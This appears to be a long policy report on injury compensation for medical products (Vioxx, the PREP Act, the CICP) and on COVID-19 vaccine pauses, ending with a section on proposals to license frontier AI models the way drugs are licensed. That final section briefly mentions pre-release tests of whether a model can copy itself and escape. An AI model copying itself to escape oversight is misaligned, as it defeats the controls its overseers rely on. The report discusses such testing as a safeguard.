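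Juries in these cases mainly had to decide whether Merck had given adequate warning and whether Vioxx had caused one person's illness. The second question was difficult for the same reason as in the vaccine compensation programme. If a drug multiplies a risk by 1.92, as Vioxx did in APPROVe, it is responsible for about 48 percent of the cases among its users (0.92 ÷ 1.92), just under the "more likely than not" threshold. For heart problems alone, the relative risk was 2.80, which raises the share to 64 percent. A claimant's chances could therefore depend on which figure the jury accepted, as well as on whether the person smoked or had high blood pressure. A jury could believe that Merck had hidden the risk and still doubt that Vioxx had caused a particular heart attack, so Merck's victories did not clear it of concealment.

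On 9 November 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the nearly 27,000 pending lawsuits, an average of about $180,000 each before legal fees. It had already set aside $1.9 billion to fight them. Merck admitted no fault, and each claimant had to qualify individually for payment. The settlement reflected what both sides expected further trials to cost them, and did not decide whether Merck had concealed Vioxx's risks or whether the drug's benefits outweighed them.

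In 2011 Merck paid another $950 million to settle a federal investigation. It pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour for promoting Vioxx to treat rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use. Merck settled the government's separate claim that it had misled people about the heart risk, but as in the earlier lawsuits, it paid without admitting wrongdoing.

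## The PREP Act and compensation for COVID-19 countermeasures

Thousands of people could sue Merck over Vioxx, and their lawsuits made the company's internal documents public, but Americans who believe a COVID-19 vaccine injured them can almost never sue its maker. The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005 lets the federal government shield companies from lawsuits over products meant for a health emergency. Injured people can apply instead to a government fund, the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, which had paid 60 COVID-19 claims by June 2026.

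Congress passed the Act after the attacks of September 2001, the anthrax letters and warnings of an influenza pandemic. Lawmakers worried that fear of lawsuits would stop companies from developing emergency drugs and vaccines, according to *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026), a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF. *Tort Immunity Waiver for Vaccine Injuries* recounts that Senator Edward Kennedy, who voted against making it harder to sue drug companies, called the bill a "Christmas gift to the drug industry" that left ordinary people with coal.

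### What a declaration does

The PREP Act's legal protection begins when the Secretary of Health and Human Services issues a declaration that names a health threat and the products, or countermeasures, to be used against it. People then cannot sue manufacturers, distributors, officials who plan vaccination programmes, the doctors and pharmacists who give the vaccine, or the United States over losses that arise from making, distributing, giving or using those products. No court can review the Secretary's decision to issue a declaration.

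Some declarations are narrow. In May 2026 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the current Secretary, issued one that covered only the antiviral drug favipiravir, for treating people exposed to a hantavirus. It ran only until 18 July, according to a statement quoted in mahadailybrief's *Daily Brief 5/24/26* (2026).

The COVID-19 declaration is much broader. Secretary Alex Azar issued it on 10 March 2020, and the department has amended it 12 times. The Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* describes one amendment that protected pharmacists who gave children their routine vaccines. Another amendment stated that immunity could cover a decision not to give someone a countermeasure.

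HHS's *12th Amendment to Declaration Under the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act* (2024) extended the declaration until 31 December 2029. The official public health emergency ended in May 2023, but the Act also allows a declaration when there is a credible risk of a future emergency. The department cited continuing outbreaks and the need to stockpile vaccines. If nobody shortens the declaration, the immunity will have lasted almost ten years, including more than six and a half after the emergency ended.

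The government is separately ending the declarations that let the FDA authorise unapproved COVID-19 products for emergency use. The declaration for medical devices ends in December 2026 and the one for drugs and vaccines in June 2027. This will not end immunity for products with full FDA approval, according to *HHS Secretary Kennedy terminates EUA authorization declarations for certain drugs and medical* in the newsletter thevaccinecourt. Kennedy could end the PREP declaration early, but that would probably expose companies to lawsuits only over later doses, so it would not help people vaccinated in 2021.

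### The exception for wilful misconduct

A person can still sue over a death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the Act defines very narrowly. The company must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm would very probably outweigh the benefit.

The claimant has to prove all this by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases, before a panel of three federal judges. If the FDA regulates the product, a manufacturer's conduct does not count as wilful misconduct unless the government has already taken enforcement action over it. *The Two-Part Government Shield*, written by a patient who blames a COVID-19 vaccine for her injuries, calls the exception an impossible trap because federal agencies have taken no such action.

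Under this definition, a company could hide a serious side effect and keep its immunity if the vaccine still did more good than harm. Merck withheld evidence of extra deaths from Vioxx, but a narrow majority of the FDA's advisers still supported selling it. Someone suing under the PREP Act's definition would have struggled to prove that the drug's harm very probably outweighed its benefit. The 1986 vaccine law is stricter on this point, because it removes some of manufacturers' protection if they intentionally withhold safety information.

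### Making a claim

An injured person applies to HRSA, which also runs the ordinary vaccine injury programme. They must apply within one year of receiving the vaccine, even if the first symptom appeared months later. Claimants send in their medical records, and the agency's medical and legal staff decide the case without a hearing. The countermeasures programme does not pay for a lawyer.

Claimants must show with "compelling, reliable, valid, medical and scientific evidence" that the countermeasure directly caused a serious injury or death. An illness does not qualify merely because it began soon after vaccination. The government has published tables of injuries that it presumes were caused by countermeasures for smallpox and pandemic influenza, but it had no such table for COVID-19 in late November 2026.

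Suppose a vaccine caused 60 of every 100 cases of an illness among its recipients, and doctors could not tell which 60. In the ordinary programme, each claimant could argue that the vaccine more likely than not caused their illness. An official who required compelling evidence in each case could refuse all 100. Dorit Reiss, a law professor who supports immunity for manufacturers, adds in *Liability for COVID-19 Vaccine Harms* that strong evidence may not exist when a vaccine is new. The one-year deadline worsens this problem by making people file before researchers have had much time to study the injury.

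Successful claimants receive compensation for medical costs and lost income that no insurer or other programme has covered, but nothing for pain and suffering, so awards can be tiny. HRSA (2025) lists a payment of $30.93 to someone who developed Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 2009 swine flu vaccine. When a vaccine kills someone, the family can receive a death benefit modelled on the one for public safety officers. *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (thevaccinecourt, 2026) reports that the most recent death benefit was $370,376 and counts three compensated deaths from COVID-19 vaccines.

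A claimant who loses has 60 days to ask for reconsideration. The department handles that review itself, and the claimant cannot appeal to a court.

### What the programme has decided and paid

HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026) gives these figures for COVID-19 claims as of 1 June 2026:

| Outcome | Claims |
|---|---|
| Filed | 14,152 |
| Still undecided | 6,745 |
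| Refused: medical records not submitted | 2,944 |
| Refused: missed the deadline | 2,633 |
| Refused: not enough proof, or no covered injury | 1,457 |
| Refused: product not covered or not specified | 264 |
| Accepted | 109 |
| Accepted and paid | 60 |

HRSA accepted only 1.5 percent of the 7,407 claims it decided, but it refused three-quarters of them because of missing records or a missed deadline. It accepted about 7 percent of the 1,566 claims it judged on the evidence, while 74 percent of the decided petitions filed in the ordinary programme since 2006 succeeded. The stricter standard of proof for COVID-19 claims is probably one reason for the gap. Another may be that the ordinary programme's fund pays lawyers, who collect the records and turn away hopeless cases.

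KFF calculates that people filed about 16 claims per million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 2.6 per million for vaccines in the ordinary programme. But the emergency programme accepted only 0.14 claims per million doses, while the ordinary one compensated 1.89. These differences don't show how dangerous the COVID-19 vaccines were, because publicity leads people to file claims and the two programmes require different proof.

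Between 2010 and March 2026, the emergency programme paid about $13 million on 81 claims for all countermeasures. KFF found that 60 of those payments were under $10,000 and that one award of $5.9 million, for a clotting disorder after COVID-19 vaccination, made up nearly half the total.

The programme was built for much smaller emergencies. *COVID-19*, a report from Congress's audit office, GAO, says it received 491 claims in its first decade and then 13,333 in response to the pandemic. It depends on annual appropriations, whereas the ordinary programme has a trust fund that held $4.66 billion in September 2025. *Tort Immunity Waiver for Vaccine Injuries* cites a 2022 estimate that paying COVID-19 claims at this programme's historical rate would cost $21 million, nearly five times its balance.

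### Comparison with the ordinary programme and Britain

Britain added COVID-19 vaccines to its existing Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme, which dates from 1979. The table gives the British rules in force during the pandemic:

| | Ordinary US programme | US emergency programme | British scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | Three years from the first symptom | One year from vaccination | Six years from vaccination, or until age 21 if later |
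| Proof | Cause more likely than not, or presumed for listed injuries | Compelling evidence of direct cause | Cause more likely than not, and 60 percent disability |
| Payment | Medical costs, lost earnings, up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, lawyers' fees | Medical costs and lost income not covered elsewhere, or a death benefit | A single payment of £120,000 |
| Appeal | Federal courts | Reconsideration within the department | Independent tribunal |

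The British scheme has a harsh cut-off, paying £120,000 for a 60 percent disability and nothing for a 55 percent disability. It also pays a young parent who will never work again the same amount as a retired person. But people who accept the payment keep the right to sue. The British government protected supply by promising to cover manufacturers' liability, so that lawsuits would not put the companies' finances at risk, and Congress could have done the same.

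### Speed and supply

Pfizer developed its COVID-19 vaccine and had it cleared for use within eight months, whereas the mumps vaccine had taken four years. A company that moves this fast has to sell its product before anyone can know its rare side effects. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine in a trial and none suffers a particular injury, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 20,000. A vaccine with that injury rate would have about a 5 percent chance of injuring nobody in the trial. If 100 million people then took the vaccine, it could injure anywhere from zero to 15,000 of them. At $1 million each, 15,000 injuries would cost $15 billion.

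An insurer would find it very hard to set a premium for that range. It also couldn't rely on good results in one place to offset bad ones elsewhere, since everyone would receive the same product within a few months. Insurers had refused to cover the swine flu vaccine in 1976, and Congress had good reason to expect them to do the same in a new pandemic.

Reiss argues that even unfounded lawsuits can drive manufacturers away because most vaccines earn little. COVID-19 vaccines turned out to be an exception. Sales of Pfizer's vaccine exceeded $37 billion in 2022, enough to cover the $15 billion in the example. However, nobody knew in March 2020 which vaccines would work, and a promise of legal immunity made after the profits arrived would have come too late to encourage manufacturers.

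Manufacturers made similar demands abroad. Some were slow to supply poorer countries, and the World Health Organization set up a no-fault fund for recipients of vaccines from COVAX, the international programme that distributed them. *Tort Immunity Waiver for Vaccine Injuries* treats the manufacturers' later participation as proof that protection from liability works. Their participation is only suggestive evidence, because nobody knows whether they would eventually have taken part without the fund. In *Vaccine-Related Liability*, Winter, Fletcher and Margolis propose a permanent global compensation scheme, possibly created by treaty, so that governments do not have to negotiate one during the next pandemic.

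### The cost to injured people and to trust

These are strong reasons to protect manufacturers, but they do little to justify such low payments to injured people. Vaccination helped protect hospitals and other patients as well as the recipients, and some employers required it. The reciprocity argument for compensation is therefore at least as strong for COVID-19 vaccines as for routine ones. Reiss accepts immunity for manufacturers but still thinks the public should compensate injured people quickly and generously.

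A lack of money was not the main obstacle to compensation. The ordinary programme's tax of 75 cents a dose would have raised about $500 million if manufacturers had paid it on the roughly 670 million doses that Americans received by May 2023. This is nearly 40 times the total that the emergency programme had paid by March 2026.

Reiss also expects people to accept vaccines more readily if they know a fund will help them when something goes wrong. This is plausible, although she cites no study that measures the effect. A programme that refuses almost everyone also gives opponents of vaccination an easy argument, even when most refusals are due to late claims or missing records.

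The case for immunity was much stronger in 2020 than it is now that manufacturers have years of safety data and sell COVID-19 vaccines commercially. In August 2026 the FDA approved an influenza vaccine from Moderna that uses the same mRNA technology as its COVID-19 vaccine. *Has a mRNA Influenza vaccine entered the NVICP?* reports that the ordinary compensation programme covers the influenza vaccine. A patient injured by it therefore has three years to file a claim and access to a court, while a patient with the same injury from Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine has one year and no appeal.

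### Lawsuits and reform bills

The PREP Act does not stop people from suing, so companies and clinics still have to persuade a judge that the immunity applies. In March 2025, the North Carolina Supreme Court found a limit to that immunity in *Happel v. Guilford County Board of Education*. A clinic at a high school had given a 14-year-old boy a COVID-19 vaccine against his wishes and without his mother's consent. The court ruled that the Act barred the mother and son's ordinary injury claims but not their claims under the state constitution. The ruling may help people vaccinated without consent, but it is little use to someone who agreed to the vaccine and suffered a side effect.

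A May 2026 lawsuit by Erica Samp asks a court to order the government to create the missing COVID-19 injury table, which she argues the PREP Act requires. Samp alleges that two doses of Moderna's vaccine in 2021 damaged her brain, sight and hearing. HRSA refused her claim in 2024 for lack of clear evidence. *RFK Jr. to Create COVID Vaccine Injury Table* reported that Kennedy's department planned to propose a table in November 2026 and take public comments into early 2027. The article appeared in The Defender, the news site of an anti-vaccine group that Kennedy co-founded.

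The Act requires the same compelling evidence to put an injury on a table, so a lawful COVID-19 table might list few injuries. Lawyers expect the department to consider myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that federal agencies already link to some of the vaccines. A table could still help many people, because the programme's regulations give people another year to file when a new table covers their injury. Some of the 2,633 claimants who missed the original deadline might then be able to file again.

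In July 2026 Representatives Lloyd Doggett, a Democrat, and Lloyd Smucker, a Republican, proposed a broader change. Their Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act would move pending COVID-19 vaccine claims to the ordinary programme, according to the Office of Rep. Lloyd Smucker. The law firm mctlaw (2026), which advised on the bill and represents injured people, says it would also raise the limits on compensation and give claimants five years to file.

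Moving the claims to the ordinary programme would give people a fairer hearing but could make them wait longer. KFF's figures imply that about 4,150 COVID-19 vaccine claims were undecided in March 2026. Adding them to the 3,400 petitions already pending in the programme would raise the average caseload of its eight special masters from about 425 to more than 900. An earlier version of the bill, which did not advance, would have added special masters.

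Representative Chip Roy wants to remove the immunity altogether. In February 2025 he reintroduced the LIABLE Act, which would let people sue manufacturers for any losses their COVID-19 vaccines caused. Claimants could then obtain company documents that the compensation programme never receives. But companies made these vaccines in 2020 on the understanding that they had immunity. If Congress withdrew it, manufacturers would have less reason to trust the same promise in another pandemic.

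## Pauses of COVID-19 vaccines over rare harms

In spring 2021, several European countries stopped using AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, and the United States stopped using Johnson & Johnson's, after a few recipients developed dangerous blood clots. That autumn, Nordic countries stopped giving Moderna's vaccine to some young people because it occasionally inflamed the heart. Governments had largely shielded the manufacturers from the cost of injury lawsuits, so regulators were mainly responsible for finding and limiting these harms. They had to judge within days whether stopping a vaccine during a pandemic would hurt more people than the side effect would.

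### The European pauses, March 2021

Denmark suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine on 11 March 2021, and Iceland and Norway followed the same day, according to The Local's *Why has German decided to suspend use of the AstraZeneca jab?* *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021), a statement from Germany's vaccine regulator, the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut, reported 30 clotting events among more than 5 million vaccinated Europeans, no more than normal. That total made the evidence of harm look weak, but a few very unusual clots are easy to miss in such a total because clots in the legs and lungs are common.

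German officials then looked separately at one rare type, cerebral venous sinus thrombosis, in which a clot blocks a vein that drains blood from the brain. By 15 March the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut knew of seven cases among 1.6 million vaccinations, and three of the patients had died. The Local reported that 2 to 5 people in a million normally have this clot each year. At that rate, 1.6 million people would have 0.1 to 0.4 cases in 16 days, the period in which the German patients fell ill, so seven cases was about 20 times the higher figure.

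The patients also had too few platelets, which usually causes bleeding rather than clotting. Germany suspended the vaccine that day, when the country was recording about 80 confirmed infections per 100,000 people a week. Klaus Cichutek, the institute's president, thought it right "to pause for a moment" and compare the findings with European data, as SABC News' *Germany pauses AstraZeneca COVID-19 shots as a precaution* reported.

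The European Medicines Agency (EMA) concluded on 18 March that the AstraZeneca vaccine's benefits still outweighed its risks. It had reviewed 18 cases of the brain clot and 7 of more widespread clotting among about 20 million people, according to the Cyprus Press and Information Office's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021). Germany resumed vaccination the next day with a new warning, but on 30 March it restricted the vaccine mainly to people aged 60 and over, and Denmark never resumed using it.

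Britain had given far more doses than Germany but had found less evidence of the danger. According to an expert report for the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025), the British medicines regulator received three reports in February of clots with low platelets among more than 8 million recipients, about a tenth of the German rate. Britain had vaccinated its oldest people first, whereas several continental countries had initially reserved AstraZeneca's vaccine for younger adults. Younger adults turned out to be more susceptible, so Germany's programme was more likely to reveal the danger despite being smaller.

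### How the clots form

Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *Occurrence of Cerebral Venous Thrombosis after Vaccination with COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* describes how Andreas Greinacher of Greifswald University Hospital investigated the cause with European colleagues. The combination of clots and low platelets resembled a rare reaction to heparin, a common anti-clotting drug. Greinacher's group found that patients had antibodies against platelet factor 4, a protein that platelets release. The antibodies and the protein form clusters that activate more platelets, which clump together. This uses up platelets, so a patient can have a clot in the brain and bleed elsewhere.

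This discovery changed the treatment. Doctors usually give heparin for a clot and may transfuse platelets when a patient has too few, but either could make this disorder worse. They learned to use other anti-clotting drugs instead, along with infusions of donated antibodies to interrupt the reaction.

On 7 April the EMA announced a possible link between AstraZeneca's vaccine and blood clots. EMA's *AstraZeneca’s COVID-19 vaccine* (2021) describes a review of 62 brain clots and 24 abdominal clots, 18 of them fatal, among about 25 million people. The British regulator estimated the risk at about 4 cases per million doses. This estimate was too low, partly because doctors were still recognising and reporting earlier cases. By November 2022 the British estimate was 21.8 per million doses for people under 50 and 11.3 for older people.

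### The American pause, April 2021

On 13 April 2021 the US government recommended pausing Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Schuchat and Marks (2021), in *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine*, reported six cases of brain clots with low platelets among more than 6.8 million doses given. All six patients were women aged 18 to 48, and one had died.

Chance alone could have produced about one ordinary brain clot in that many people within two weeks. The six cases were stronger evidence because European doctors had just described the same unusual combination. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine also resembled AstraZeneca's in using a modified adenovirus, a type of cold virus, to carry genetic instructions into cells.

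The United States was recording roughly 70,000 confirmed infections a day, or 150 per 100,000 people a week, nearly twice the German rate in March. But it could more easily do without one vaccine, because Pfizer and Moderna had supplied about 96 percent of its doses. Janet Woodcock, the acting head of the FDA, who had earlier overseen thalidomide's return, said officials "needed to alert the public", according to The Hospitalist. They also wanted doctors to learn to recognise and treat the disorder.

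The pause ended on 23 April. By then officials knew of 15 cases, all in women, among about 8 million recipients. The FDA added a warning but set no age limit.

### The British age limits

Britain never paused AstraZeneca's vaccine. On 7 April its vaccine advisers, the JCVI (2021), recommended offering healthy adults under 30 a different vaccine if one was available. The regulator's public briefing used charts from Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication that compared clots caused by the vaccine with intensive-care admissions it prevented (*Communicating the potential benefits and harms of the Astra-Zeneca COVID-19 vaccine*, 2021). The researchers explained in *Putting risks into context* (The BMJ, 2021) that they chose intensive care because they thought people would find it about as frightening as the clots.

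In March about 2 people in 10,000 were catching the virus each day. If that continued for 16 weeks, or 112 days, about 2.2 percent of people would be infected (1 − (1 − 0.0002)^112), or roughly 2,200 in every 100,000. The Centre's figures imply that about 1 infection in 2,300 among people aged 20 to 29 led to intensive care, so 2,200 infections would cause just under one admission. The Centre assumed that the vaccine prevented 80 percent of admissions, so vaccinating 100,000 people in this age group would prevent about 0.8 admissions. It estimated that vaccinating them would also cause 1.1 clots.

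The table shows how the result for this age group changed with the infection rate:

| Infection level in Britain | New infections per 10,000 people a day | Infected within 16 weeks | Intensive-care admissions prevented per 100,000 | Clots caused per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the second wave | 20 | 20.1% | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| February 2021 | 6 | 6.5% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| March 2021 | 2 | 2.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
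| Late April 2021 | 0.6 | 0.7% | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The last row uses the infection rate from the Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication's *Latest data from the MHRA on blood clots* (2021), with the same method and clot rate as before. The two harms are equal when about 3 in 10,000 people are infected each day. A young adult could therefore have had good reason to accept the vaccine in February and refuse it in April, even though it had not become more dangerous.

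For people aged 30 to 39, vaccination prevented 2.7 admissions and caused 0.8 clots at the March infection rate. At the late April rate, it would have prevented about 0.8 admissions. By then, doctors had also reported many more clots, an average of 10.5 per million doses across all ages. On 7 May the advisers raised the age limit to 40, provided another vaccine was available without substantial delay. The UK government's *JCVI advises on COVID-19 vaccine for people aged under 40* (2021) cites falling infections and the supply of other vaccines among the reasons.

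The comparison left out much of the benefit, because protection lasted longer than 16 weeks and vaccination also prevented milder illness and some transmission. Intensive care admissions are also a poor measure of how dangerous COVID-19 was to the oldest people. The Centre's figure was lower for people in their seventies than for those in their sixties, probably because doctors admit fewer frail patients to intensive care.

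The charts also compared vaccination with no vaccination, although many people could soon get Pfizer's vaccine instead. At the March infection rate, each week of waiting meant about 0.05 more admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties. They could have waited about five months for a different vaccine before the added admissions outweighed the clots avoided. People in their sixties, who faced 14.1 preventable admissions and 0.2 clots, could have waited less than two days.

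Defenders of the vaccine often pointed out that COVID-19 itself causes clots. One study in the Inquiry's expert report found 3 extra brain clots per million people vaccinated and 9 per million people infected. Comparing these figures directly is misleading, because everyone vaccinated faces the vaccine's risk, but only some unvaccinated people catch the virus. About a third of unvaccinated people would have to be infected before the disease caused as many brain clots as the vaccine. That was plausible over several years, but not over four months at the infection rates in the table.

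### The Nordic limits on Moderna's vaccine

In June 2021, Britain added a warning about myocarditis (heart inflammation) to Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines. On 6 October, Sweden suspended Moderna's vaccine for everyone born in 1991 or later, according to Cyprus Mail's *Sweden, Denmark pause Moderna vaccine for younger age groups* (2021). Denmark announced a limit on the vaccine's use in people under 18, and Finland switched men under 30 to Pfizer's vaccine on 7 October. Norway repeated its advice that young men choose Pfizer's.

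Reuters reported that the countries relied on an unpublished Nordic study. Outsiders therefore could not yet check the number of cases behind the decision. The later results covered 23 million people. Among men aged 16 to 24, Moderna's vaccine caused about 18.4 extra cases per 100,000 in the four weeks after the second dose, compared with 5.6 for Pfizer's.

About 81,000 young Swedes had received one dose of Moderna's vaccine, according to Virgin Radio Dubai's *Sweden pauses use of Moderna COVID vaccine for younger age groups*. If half were male and the later rates applied to all of these men, a second dose of Moderna's would have caused about 7 cases among them, while a second dose of Pfizer's would have caused about 2 if mixing the vaccines added no risk.

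Most cases were mild. In a North American study of 139 adolescents and young adults with suspected myocarditis after vaccination, about one in five needed intensive care and none died. But switching vaccines had very little downside, because Sweden was recording only about 40 confirmed infections per 100,000 people a week and Pfizer's vaccine was readily available.

Moderna replied in *Statement on Myocarditis and Pericarditis* (2021) that COVID-19 substantially raised the risk of myocarditis, which was true of the population as a whole. But a later British study found that men under 40 had a higher risk after a second Moderna dose than after a positive COVID-19 test. The comparison with infection was also irrelevant for a young man who could get Pfizer's vaccine, which would protect him from COVID-19 too.

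### What the pauses gained and cost

A short pause over a side effect helps only if officials use the time to change who gets the vaccine or how doctors treat the injury. Otherwise, everyone receives the same vaccine a few days later and faces the same risk.

Treatment probably improved. By 1 April 2021, 19 of the 62 known British cases (31 percent) had been fatal, compared with 18 percent of the 445 cases reported by November 2022. Some of that fall must have come from recognising milder cases, so better treatment cannot explain all of it. Warnings could also have reached doctors without a pause, as they did in Britain, although stopping a vaccine attracts more attention than sending a letter.

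Even a short delay in vaccination can do more harm than the clots. At Britain's March infection rate, a four-day delay, the length of Germany's pause, would have caused about 0.5 intensive-care admissions per 100,000 people in their sixties, compared with 0.2 clots caused by the vaccine. For people in their twenties, the delay would have caused 0.03 admissions per 100,000, compared with 1.1 clots. The physicist Davide Faranda and colleagues modelled the French and Italian interruptions in 2021 and concluded that the delays would cause many more deaths than the clots. Their comparison did not include any benefit from what doctors might learn during the pause.

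Lost trust could have done more harm than the delay. If 1 in 28 people in their sixties had refused vaccination altogether because of the pause, their refusal would have done as much harm over 16 weeks as a four-day delay for the whole group. YouGov polls in March 2021 found that more than half of Germans and French people considered AstraZeneca's vaccine unsafe, while about three-quarters of Britons thought it safe. The pauses probably contributed to this difference but were not the only cause. In January, President Emmanuel Macron had already called the vaccine "quasi-ineffective" for older people.

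American evidence is also ambiguous. Daily doses peaked in the week of the pause and fell by more than a third within about a month. But most of those doses came from Pfizer and Moderna, and many of the people most eager to be vaccinated already had been, so the decline would probably have begun that spring even without the pause.

Supporters saw the American pause as proof that the safety system worked. The union SEIU told its members in *Important Information Regarding the Johnson & Johnson Vaccine* (2021) that the pause was "clear evidence" of the FDA's care. The pause showed that officials could detect a risk of about one in a million, but detecting a risk does not show that stopping the vaccine was the best response, as RotaShield's withdrawal had already demonstrated.

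The American pause was easier to defend than the European ones, because most Americans could get another vaccine at once. Germany's known clot cases were all in people younger than 63, according to Health Policy Watch's *Germany suspends use of AstraZeneca*, and Britain had already vaccinated millions of older people with few reported clots. Pausing only for younger adults would have kept most of the benefit with much less harm to the people most likely to die of COVID-19.

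The European pauses also affected countries with fewer alternative vaccines. The Democratic Republic of the Congo postponed its AstraZeneca programme after the pauses and later gave up about 1.3 million of its 1.7 million doses because it could not use them before they expired.

### What the companies knew and disclosed

There is no good evidence that AstraZeneca or Johnson & Johnson knew, before their vaccines went on sale, that the vaccines could cause the clotting disorder. At 20 cases per million, a trial that vaccinated 20,000 people would on average have produced 0.4 cases, and AstraZeneca's large trials found no sign of the clots. Johnson & Johnson had one warning in October 2020, when it paused its main trial after a vaccinated 25-year-old man developed a brain clot. Doctors later recognised that he also had low platelets, but a single case could not show that the vaccine was responsible.

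AstraZeneca influenced the British warning. On 4 April 2021 the regulator's medicines advisers recommended that the vaccine's authorisation mention a less favourable balance of benefits and risks for people under 40. Two days later the company presented its analysis of cases worldwide, in which brain clots were more common in younger people but there was no clear age cut-off. The advisers then dropped the age limit from their recommendation. The company's conclusion was reasonable, because the risk changed gradually with age. Setting an age limit required comparing that risk with the benefit, as the JCVI did the next day.

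Regulators disclosed the clots within weeks of recognising them, so it would be hard to accuse them of concealment. The risks of AstraZeneca's vaccine outweighed its benefits for a healthy 25-year-old who could soon get Pfizer's, but the benefits far outweighed the risks for a 65-year-old who would otherwise have had to wait for a vaccine.

Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement*, which presented the UK Inquiry's findings on vaccines in April 2026, concluded that officials had identified safety concerns quickly. It cited an estimate that COVID-19 vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. The Inquiry's expert report approved of the British response but said that working more closely with European regulators could have revealed the clots sooner. Hallett wanted regulators to have up-to-date patient data from the whole country, and found that Britain's compensation scheme did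 too little for injured people.

### The vaccines in 2026

Neither clot-linked vaccine is still in use in the countries that debated the pauses. In May 2022 the FDA restricted Johnson & Johnson's vaccine to adults who could not or would not take another, and in June 2023 it revoked the authorisation at the company's request. AstraZeneca withdrew its vaccine from the British and EU markets in May 2024, citing low demand. Both vaccines lost their main advantage once safer alternatives were plentiful.

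In June 2025 the FDA required Pfizer and Moderna to state on their vaccine labels how often myocarditis and pericarditis (inflammation of the heart's lining) occur. The agency estimated about 8 cases per million doses of the 2023–2024 vaccines among people under 65, and about 27 per million among males aged 12 to 24. Those figures cover only the first week after a dose, so they cannot be compared directly with the Nordic results. Pfizer (2026) still identifies males aged 12 to 24 as the group most often affected.

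The debate has since shifted to whether healthy younger people need the vaccine. In August 2026 the FDA approved updated vaccines only for people aged 65 and over and younger people with a condition that puts them at high risk. KSL's *FDA approves updated COVID-19 vaccines* also reports that federal officials now advise everyone aged six months and older to consult a health care provider before vaccination, while most medical organisations still recommend the vaccine. The European Commission authorised Pfizer's updated vaccine for everyone aged six months and older, according to Express Pharma's *European Commission authorizes Pfizer and BioNTech XFG-adapted COVID-19 vaccine* (2026).

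Most people now have some immunity from earlier infection or vaccination, so another dose benefits a healthy young man less than it did in 2021. That makes even a small risk of myocarditis harder to accept. But myocarditis cannot explain why the FDA excludes a healthy woman of 60, who is much less likely to develop it. FDA leaders argued in 2025 that companies should first run randomised trials to show that healthy people under 65 still benefit. Such trials would reduce the uncertainty, but the vaccine could be harder to get in the meantime.

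## Proposals to license AI like drugs, 2023 to 2026

The FDA could limit the 2026 COVID-19 vaccines to older and sicker people because Pfizer and Moderna cannot sell a vaccine in the United States without its approval. No American agency has that general power over AI models. Since 2023, researchers, senators and some AI executives have proposed creating an agency that does, while others have asked whether a method designed for drugs could work for a frontier model. In June 2026 the US government ordered a voluntary review of new models, and ten days later it used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models off the market.

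### From a Senate hearing to a detailed scheme

The idea of licensing AI like drugs is older than ChatGPT; Andrew Tutt, a lawyer, published "An FDA for Algorithms" in 2017. The idea became prominent on 16 May 2023, when Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and well-known critic of AI companies, told a Senate subcommittee that an FDA-like body should evaluate large releases of AI, "balancing risks and benefit" (quoted by Carpenter and Ezell).

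Sam Altman of OpenAI testified at the same hearing. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) quotes his proposal for an agency that would license any project above a certain capability level and could revoke the licence. He also wanted independent audits and specific safety tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework that would require developers to test models before release and report harmful incidents to keep a licence.

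Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop made a much fuller comparison with drug regulation in *Safe Before Sale*, a December 2023 report for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. They emphasised that the FDA's power comes from more than a single decision before sale. Its inspectors can examine a company's data, processes and systems at will, and companies must report failures to a central registry. *Certified Safe* praises their recommendations but notes that Stein and Dunlop did not design a system in detail or assess whether approval would work for AI.

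The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, published its own study in August 2024. By then its leaders considered any kind of premarket enforcement "a distant prospect", and they took no position on whether the country needed a new agency. They thought FDA-style review would work best for particular applications, such as software used in hiring or health care, because a regulator can check whether such a product works. They suggested that financial regulators, who try to prevent one bank's failure from spreading, might be a better guide for the general-purpose models on which these applications are built.

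### How a model would get its licence

*Certified Safe*, also from 2024, sets out the most complete scheme. It outlines a Federal AI Administration that would sit within the US Department of Energy. A developer would need the agency's permission to train a model and again to release it.

The scheme would apply to any model whose developer planned to train it with more than 10^26 floating point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps in a computer. No model had reached that threshold when *Certified Safe* appeared, but the report estimated that the computing power used in training was growing more than fourfold each year. At that rate, a company using a fifth of the threshold would cross it in about 14 months, so the scheme would probably cover the leading models of 2026.

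| Phase | What the developer does | What it needs before going on |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Estimates how much computing power the model will use | A report to the agency |
| Before training | Describes the design, data, schedule, expected abilities, safety measures and security | Permission to train |
| Training | Tests saved versions of the model and plans the final experiments | An agreed list of requirements, an agreed test plan and a finished model |
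| Review | Runs the experiments and argues that the model meets each requirement | Permission to release, with conditions |
| After release | Reports incidents, repeats tests and admits inspectors | Continued compliance |

A board would decide at each stage. Its members would be independent machine learning experts, the agency's senior inspectors and officials on the project, and any consultants the board requested. They would have full access to the model, including its weights.

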